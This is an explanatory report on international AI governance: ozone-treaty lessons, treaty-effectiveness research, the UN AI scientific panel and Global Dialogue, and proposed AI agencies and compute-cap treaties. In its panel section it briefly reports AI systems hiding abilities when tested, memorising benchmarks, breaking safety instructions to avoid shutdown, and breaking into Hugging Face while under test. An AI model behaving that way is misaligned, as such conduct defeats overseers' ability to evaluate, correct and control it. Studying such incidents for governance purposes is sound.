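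Companies knew of promising substitutes for CFCs before 1987, but the treaty created a market for these chemicals, so the common claim that substitutes were already at hand is partly hindsight. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, and its chairman wrote to the Senate that the science did not justify "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. DuPont changed its position in 1988. After the treaty, patents mentioning CFC substitutes rose to more than double the number expected without it.

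The scholars Charles Sabel and David Victor make a similar point, according to International Science Council coverage of their work. Companies and local regulators had to find solutions together, under regular monitoring, because the protocol did not prescribe them. Sabel and Victor think climate policy could copy this approach, though they accept that a few chemicals are an easier target than all greenhouse gases.

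Buyers wanted cold food, and they could still have it without CFCs. This is the reason for the phase-out's success that applies least to nuclear weapons and advanced AI. A government that wants a nuclear deterrent or the most capable AI system wants the thing a treaty would restrict, and a safer product that does less is a poor substitute.

The United States also stood to gain more than it would spend even if it acted alone, mainly by avoiding skin cancer. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the ozone treaties with preventing 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths in the United States by 2100. Those figures depend on all countries acting, but the United States used so many CFCs that it could achieve a good part of the benefit by itself, so it had little reason to wait for others.

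Smaller countries could not change the ozone layer much on their own. For them, joining made sense if

own benefit + payments from the Fund + trade saved > cost of conversion

In an invented example, a country would stay out if conversion cost $100 million and its own cuts brought it only $10 million in better health. If the Fund paid $70 million and staying out would cost $30 million in lost trade, the benefits of joining would total $110 million and the country would join. Similar payments and trade restrictions could work for other technologies if a group of large markets agreed to use them. The first condition, that the leading producer would restrain itself anyway, is much harder to arrange because it depends on that producer's government believing the harm is real and would fall on its own people.

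### What 224 studies found

One treaty's success is weak evidence of how well treaties work in general. The largest attempt to find out is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team spent about ten years on it and searched 11 databases with 24,096 records. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. Of these, 82 reported results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools estimates from many studies. The team converted the results to a common statistical scale to combine outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour.

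Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect on average, and some results were the opposite of what was intended. Child labour, for instance, increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by team members Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them.

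The team compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. The other three were procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have smaller effects, possibly because each additional government weakens the text. The Montreal Protocol partly fits this pattern, since about two dozen governments signed it in 1987 and the rest of the world joined later.

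The meta-analysis's title overstates its evidence. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many of these treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which are very different findings. The meta-analysis also covers only 53 treaties, by a team member's count in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. More than 250,000 exist, although many are between two countries and therefore outside its scope.

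Selection is a more serious problem. Countries choose which treaties to join, so members differ from non-members before a treaty has any effect. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) tested how badly this can mislead researchers. They added membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the GATT, as a possible cause in 94 statistical models from 16 published studies. Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect on 34% of outcomes that had little or nothing to do with trade rules, compared with the roughly 5% that chance alone should produce.

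This weakens the review's one positive result. Poirier and Hoffman report that, among studies of social and civil liberties outcomes, the GATT had two of the largest intended effects, which were that it seemed to reduce child labour and ease migration to new members. Chaudoin and colleagues would expect false positives for outcomes like these. But *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to comply and still change what they do afterwards.

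Publication bias probably doesn't explain the disappointing results, because journal editors tend to prefer studies that find an effect. If anything, including unpublished studies would make treaties look worse. Publication bias could, however, have inflated the results for trade.

Most of these studies compare members with non-members, or a country before and after it joined, and both comparisons can miss some of a treaty's effects. The Montreal Protocol now has no non-members, and its benefits reached outsiders early because they too could buy the new refrigerants. Companies also started looking for substitutes once governments had signed, before the treaty was in force. The review found larger effects at signature than at ratification, which fits this account, but a study that measures change from ratification would count those early changes as part of the "before" period.

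Better methods can change estimates of what particular treaties achieved. The London School of Economics summarises research on European air pollution agreements that lack strong enforcement. The research found that after ten years, countries that had ratified the Geneva protocol emitted 20% less of the organic vapours that help form smog than a comparison group. It also found that earlier studies had underestimated the effects of a related sulphur agreement.

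The result on enforcement is therefore suggestive at best. It fits the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, but governments usually accept penalties where they already expect to comply, so the penalties may get credit for compliance that would have happened anyway. Hoffman has called the finding "immediately relevant" to the pandemic talks, which went on to produce a compliance committee that cannot impose penalties. Penalties might have strengthened the agreement, but they might also have discouraged governments that have yet to ratify it, and it needs sixty ratifications.

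## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

AI does not yet have an equivalent of the Montreal Protocol. The United Nations has followed the advice of its 2024 advisory body and set up a scientific panel and a conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. Neither can make rules, so their influence depends on governments trusting the panel and acting on what it finds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for earning that trust.

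### How governments approve a climate report

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Its reports go through four stages:

1. Experts draft an outline, and the member governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the scientists who lead the IPCC's working groups choose among them. For the sixth assessment they chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominees.
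3. The authors write a first draft from existing research, and outside experts comment on it. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft. The 2021 volume on climate physics drew about 78,000 comments, and the authors had to respond to each one.
4. Government delegates meet the lead authors, usually for a week or more, and approve a short summary for policymakers line by line.

Delegates can change the wording of the summary, but the authors can reject any sentence that the underlying chapters don't support. Governments accept those long chapters as a whole, without editing them.

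Supporters say this procedure gives governments ownership of the findings. A minister can't easily dismiss a summary that the country's own delegates accepted line by line, and treaty negotiators can start from it instead of reopening the science. But approval doesn't guarantee that governments will stand by the findings. In October 2018 governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

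The procedure also lets every government try to weaken sentences it dislikes. In 2014 delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared that others would use the grouping against them in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and approval has become harder as climate politics has become more bitter. An estimate of how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet is still useful after six years, but a description of what AI can do would be mostly out of date by then.

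### Forty members and few rules

The UN General Assembly created both the panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025, when it adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Every year they must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy. A July 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both bodies to non-military AI.

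The UN chose the members through an open call and an independent review. According to IT-Online, there were more than 2,600 candidates, or about 65 for each seat. The IPCC, by comparison, had about four nominees for each author's place. The Secretary-General then put a single list of 40 names to the General Assembly. The members come from 37 countries, and the United States, China and Germany have two each. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

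In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the drafting. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a bigger part in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the big technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work primarily for such companies.

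The negotiators could not agree on detailed working methods, and the resolution does not specify how the panel should decide on them. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel has no such plenary, and governments do not seem to approve its text. This makes the panel much faster, but readers know less about how it reaches its conclusions.

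Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The IPCC keeps such declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them, while the European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable database. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions do not show that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum supports the idea of the panel and sat on the advisory body that proposed it.

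Oweke writes that governments did not want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. But Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat is in that office.

### 117 votes to two

The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

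The United States had asked for the vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him alone. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

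American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. Six months earlier the United States had let the resolution through without asking for a vote, although it requested one on another text at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its objection in February came too late to change the outcome. Under a consensus rule like that of the biodiversity treaty, one objection could have left the panel without members.

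### What the panel reported

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. It covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
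- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The main finding on capabilities is that they are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

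Testing has not kept up, partly because developers design most safety tests of their own products and choose most of the data that governments see. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests. Others may detect that they are being tested, and could then hide a dangerous ability. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which act towards a goal with little supervision, will follow instructions.

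The panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". This is the Collingridge dilemma, though evidence about AI may take months to arrive instead of decades.

The panel also found large benefits, mostly where AI could build on systems that already worked. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands of patients from blindness. The screening succeeded only because a network of clinics could treat the people it identified.

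In its discussion of inequality, the panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and all other countries have 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of notable models, so they made most of the decisions about safeguards and release. AI development and testing reflect only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, so speakers of those languages may get both the worst service and the weakest protection.

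The panel defines the AI divide as a gap in the capacity to influence AI, which requires computing infrastructure, talent and competent regulators as well as access to the technology. A country that rents a foreign model can use it but has little control over its standards or safeguards. Models with downloadable weights reduce that dependence because the producer can't withdraw them, but they also let anyone remove the safeguards.

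The panel repeats the often-cited count of 118 countries outside major AI governance discussions. Days later, 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva. Even if all the other 75 UN members attended, about 88 of the delegations must have come from the 118. Attending a two-day meeting gives a country little influence, but the figure was already a poor description of who was taking part.

### A consensus without governments

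At a United Nations briefing, co-chair Ressa said that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, using data up to May. The report does not try to cover every risk and opportunity, and no member has to endorse every point. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

Ressa also called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested claims need the most evidence and negotiation. Scientists can evidently soften their own findings, much as critics of the IPCC say governments soften its summaries. The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but Tucker and colleagues complain that it presents a smooth consensus without showing who disagreed about what. This criticism seems right, and the panel could easily address it by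 publishing minority views, without giving any government a veto.

Their other objections are more mixed. They think the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophe, and too little to harms from systems already in use or to laws already in force. This is hard to judge because the panel has not explained how it chose its priorities. They also object that the report relies on evidence from developers or groups close to them, while warning about developers testing their own systems. The benchmark scores come from the research group Epoch AI, so the problem is probably smaller than the critics suggest, but outside testers still depend on developers for access.

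At the briefing, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its ability to provide evidence. That is a good reason for restraint, but parts of the report come close to making recommendations. It lists national safety institutes, public datasets and help with computing costs as ways to close the gaps it describes, and a minister could easily read the list as advice.

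The UN panel is easy to confuse with the *International AI Safety Report*, another project that Bengio leads. The report came out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, first appeared in January 2025, and covers a narrower subject than the panel does.

| | IPCC | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments behind it | 195 | UN General Assembly | 30 at the Bletchley summit |
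| Experts | 721 in the sixth assessment | 40 | 96 in the first edition |
| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the outline and summary | No approval | Nominate advisers who comment |
| Full report | Every six to seven years | Yearly | Yearly |

The two AI reports agree on a good deal, including the lack of reliable ways to measure and manage risks before release. The two expert groups share a leader and relied on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be. The second report does include authors from many countries that had no part in the first.

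### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The sessions covered AI's opportunities and wider effects, the AI divide, safety, and human rights and human oversight. The Estonian co-chair had hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment", referring to the city where governments signed the UN Charter, a binding treaty, in 1945. The Dialogue instead ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, who did not publish it until September.

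The consultations beforehand may have been more informative. They drew over 1,500 written submissions in six months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they aren't a representative sample. But the split makes sense, because most governments have no frontier developer in their country and can do little about the safety of a foreign model, while they could use computing power and trained staff immediately. Capacity-building is also partly safety work, since a regulator who can't test a chatbot in the local language can't tell whether it is safe there.

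The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs recorded. The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires investment. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of AI development. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a useful place to meet.

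These four points probably drew agreement because it is hard to imagine a government objecting to any of them. Views still differ, according to the summary, on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The South Centre's statement, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), asked for more, namely financing and measurable progress.

The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, inspect a developer or direct money. It also cannot deal with military AI if the final resolution kept the limit in the July draft, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech. The Dialogue's mandate ends before the panel's. Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, while the panel's members serve until February 2029.

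### The session in New York

That second session is due on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Besides running the conference, they must hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Getting governments to agree on a text is harder than writing down what they said, as the first co-chairs could do. If the talks work by consensus, any of 193 states can block the text.

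The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first promised the panel and the Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, says the review will take place in September 2027, while Tanner and colleagues say May. The later date would give the co-chairs a few months after the session to settle disagreements.

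The panel's next annual report should be ready for the session. The panel has also begun to publish shorter thematic briefs, with planned subjects including child safety, the environment, and whether existing governance measures work. The brief on governance measures could be the most useful to the negotiators, because the first report found dozens of governance instruments in use but very little measurement of their effects.

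### Who gets to discuss AI

Developing countries have consistently argued that rules for AI should be made in a forum where every state is represented. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, asked for their "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance. Uruguay made the same case on the bloc's behalf before the vote on the panel's members.

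In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It lifted the order 18 days later. Tucker and colleagues cite this as an example of government by discretion. Whatever the order's merits, users outside the United States lost access through a decision their own governments had no part in. A UN forum would not have prevented this, but it gives those governments a regular place to raise the matter with the United States and look for allies.

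In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The UN responds to such fears by pointing to the panel's mandate. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* says the panel is not a regulator and will not set rules or enforce standards. This is correct for now, and a yearly literature review is very unlikely to stifle an industry. But American officials are right that the UN has larger ambitions. In Geneva, Guterres called for a global system of AI governance, and IISD lists "red lines" among his four priorities. States would still have to agree to any such system, and the United States could refuse to join.

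The United States remains involved. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Participants at a July forum organised by Tanner and colleagues agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances of success.

China supports the UN's role. It voted for the panel and urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China gives up little by taking this position, because most governments want capacity-building and Chinese companies already supply much of the world with open models. China is also setting up its own AI cooperation organisation, with proposed headquarters in Shanghai, so it may not bring its main projects to the UN.

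Another criticism is that a panel reporting once a year is too slow. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four to seven months, it grows between three and eight times from one report to the next. Events can overtake the panel even faster. Within a week of the Geneva meeting, OpenAI systems under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One participant at the July forum said the breach made it more alarming how little outsiders know about companies' internal safeguards.

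The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had anticipated the problem and proposed reports every six months, with special reports on urgent topics. It also suggested a council of governments that could review the annual report and add footnotes. This would have given governments some of the ownership they have over IPCC reports, without letting them rewrite the text. The thematic briefs meet the request for speed, but they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

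Annual reports are frequent enough for much of the panel's work. The distribution of computing power, the neglect of most languages and the effects of AI on jobs don't change drastically in a year, and governments have few other global sources on them. A yearly schedule is too slow for decisions about a particular new model, which may be in use for months before the next report. Publishing more often would help only a little, because these decisions require testing the model, and the panel has no right of access to it.

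## Proposals for an international AI agency or treaty

The UN's scientific panel can describe what AI systems can do, but it cannot test a company's model or stop its training. Researchers have proposed international bodies with these powers. The proposals range in strictness from an agency that audits national regulators to a treaty that would halt most work on more capable AI and permit military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

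### Four bodies for four jobs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the tasks that may need to be done internationally and groups them into four possible institutions. It raises doubts about all four. Its eleven authors include Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which such institutions might oversee.

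| Proposed body | Job | Precedents | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | IPCC | Little research to summarise; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA; the civil aviation agency ICAO | Slow standards; states may not join; unclear which systems to cover |
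| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and spread access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Access alone may help little; dangerous technology may spread |
| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computing power for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies may withhold their models; safety experts may leave the companies that need them |

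The UN panel now does most of the commission's job. Ho and colleagues expected such a body to have too little research on the risks of advanced AI to draw on, whereas a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. They also thought that broad membership might make agreement harder, because AI has no large, settled discipline like climate science to shield experts from their governments' interests.

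By an "AI agency", most people mean the governance organisation, and nothing like it exists yet. International standards usually take years to agree, but a leading AI model can become outdated and widely available within a year. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of like-minded states could move faster, but warn that it may be harder to bring other countries in later. To attract members, the organisation could offer access to AI models or computing power, and members could refuse to import AI from countries that stayed out. The paper leaves open which procedure would be both legitimate and effective.

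### The aviation model

Civil aviation shows how an agency can raise safety standards without inspecting companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for aircraft, pilots and airlines. Each state writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own firms. ICAO's auditors then check whether the state has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working licensing system.

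ICAO cannot ground an airline, but Ho and colleagues point out that states close their airspace to flights from countries that do not meet its standards. Airlines can therefore lose their foreign routes if their government neglects its aviation regulator.

Under one proposal, an international AI agency would publish standards for testing and security, and each government would license the developers on its territory. The agency would audit national regulators, so its auditors would not need to see companies' code. Countries with poor oversight could lose customers abroad or access to the chips needed to train large models.

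Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, develops the version based on chip controls. National regulators would require a risk assessment before each of the largest training runs, and might later require their own approval as well. An international agency would certify the regulators, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar exports of advanced chips to any state without a certified regulator. To find unreported training, auditors could send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A late response could indicate that a chip was busy with undeclared work, without revealing what the work was.

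Belfield thought in 2024 that governments had already taken the first steps, but one of his examples was a US executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The aviation model's weakness is its reliance on national regulators. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US regulator, long considered among the best in the world, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification. China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did, so their power to refuse it was a useful safeguard. That power would be less useful for AI, because border agencies cannot block a model that anyone can download, and closing a market does not prevent an accident in the developer's laboratory. The aviation model therefore suits ordinary product safety better than the dangers that most worry supporters of a treaty.

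### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. Its Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty that it thinks would prevent this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They describe their numbers as best guesses and accept that no government is ready to sign.

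An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, so either could block any decision. A technical body under the Council would run the system day to day. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Amendments would take effect for all parties once the Council agreed. This would be faster than the adjustment process under the ozone treaty, because only two governments would have to agree, but other parties could be bound by changes they had no vote on.

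The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the process that produces a model from data.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The ban would begin well below today's leading models. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the cap. People could keep using existing models. For a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to submit all its code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval at the site from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving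 cars, even above the cap.

The treaty would enforce these limits by monitoring AI chips. It measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, then update it every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

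Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to verify how they are used. Scher and colleagues propose cameras, power measurements and spot checks in which inspectors rerun a declared job to see whether the results match. Slow cables could also make large-scale training impractical, because training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Monitoring devices built into the chips might eventually replace inspectors, but versions that could resist a determined government are probably two to five years away. If inspectors could not verify a chip's use, its owner would have to switch it off.

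Under the MIRI draft treaty, any party could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours and could face up to 20 inspections a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of themselves. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for the veto. They would probably find a large data centre, but the accused country could still refuse to let inspectors in.

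A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", from computer sabotage to military strikes on the hardware. The other parties, including the target if it had joined, would promise in advance not to retaliate. The Council would review each strike afterwards, again by consensus.

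Scher and colleagues base these strikes on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. This argument is weak because the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. A country outside the treaty also would not have agreed to accept a strike. The precedents they cite include the 2025 attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, which led Iran to stop cooperating with inspectors. The threat would have the same weakness against the United States or China, both nuclear powers, as Baruch's promise of certain punishment in 1946.

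### Sixteen chips and five years

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. The time a training run takes is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used)

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision the treaty uses as its standard. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 16 chips would need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

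to reach the cap. They would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in 18 days. Scher and colleagues assume a lower numerical precision, at which the chip is twice as fast, and 50% use. That brings the time to reach the cap down to two years.

Someone could also divide the work among many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, each lawful by itself, would cost about $50 million and could together reach 10^24 operations in 18 days if linking them caused no loss of efficiency, though today's methods lose a good deal over slow connections. To prevent this, the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and it would restrict research into training methods that work over long distances.

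Better algorithms threaten the cap more than hidden chips do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, matching a model trained with 10^24 operations would take far fewer operations a few years later.

| Years after the start | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 chips |
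|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1 week |

After a little over four years, training a model with the forbidden ability would take fewer than 10^22 operations, a level at which nobody needs approval. A group cheating with 16 chips could finish in about two and a half years instead of five by waiting 18 months for better algorithms and then training for 11 months. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to regulate ordinary computers. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer design behind today's chatbots saved about as much computation as two average years of progress.

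The MIRI draft would therefore ban the research as well. Governments would forbid work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, and inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Frontier companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A new algorithm can start as a few lines on a whiteboard, which inspectors have no reliable way to detect. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, but without it the compute cap would lose most of its effect within a few years.

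The draft also depends on existing models being safe enough to keep. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running those models would not obviously speed up the development of superintelligence. At the pace the UN panel reports, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown 4- to 13-fold since then. If current models can do a good share of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling use would be more invasive and might be impossible.

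### Chips and uranium

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" assume that advanced chips can be controlled much as uranium and plutonium are. In some ways chips are better suited to control. Belfield notes that the specialised goods on the nuclear export-control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Taiwan could not easily join a treaty led by China, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under a special arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

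Large AI sites are also hard to hide. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and they say finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

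Chips are also easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers, which avoids the measurement error in a reprocessing plant's accounts. But there are very many chips. If a register covered ten million and missed one in a thousand, the 10,000 missing chips could perform 10^24 operations in about three days.

The differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more once a model exists. Stealing plutonium reduces the owner's supply, and making more takes a reactor, whereas a thief can copy a model without removing the original and then make any number of further copies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works on the comparison, reports that even specialists in controlling chips see no nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model. It also describes a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found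 that Soviet spies obtained key ideas despite the security at Los Alamos. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could yet be expected to keep out organised cybercriminals, let alone a hostile state.

Civilian and dangerous uses of AI run on the same equipment. Uranium fuel for an ordinary power station needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which gives inspectors some warning, but a data centre can answer customers' questions during the day and train a forbidden model at night. Billions of people already use AI, and private companies own most of the hardware, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Switching off an AI data centre because its use is uncertain would affect far more customers than closing a reprocessing plant.

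Nuclear inspectors also have an agreed figure. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, an amount that follows from physics and does not shrink every year. Nobody knows how much computation makes an AI dangerous. Belfield reports that 10^26 operations had become the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny, while MIRI would ban everything above one-hundredth of that. These limits serve different purposes, but a hundredfold gap shows how little basis there is for choosing a number.

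The review concludes that the comparison is useful even where it fails, partly because it shows what not to copy. For example, it treats the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will reject an AI plan that locks in one country's advantage.

### What the public calls demand

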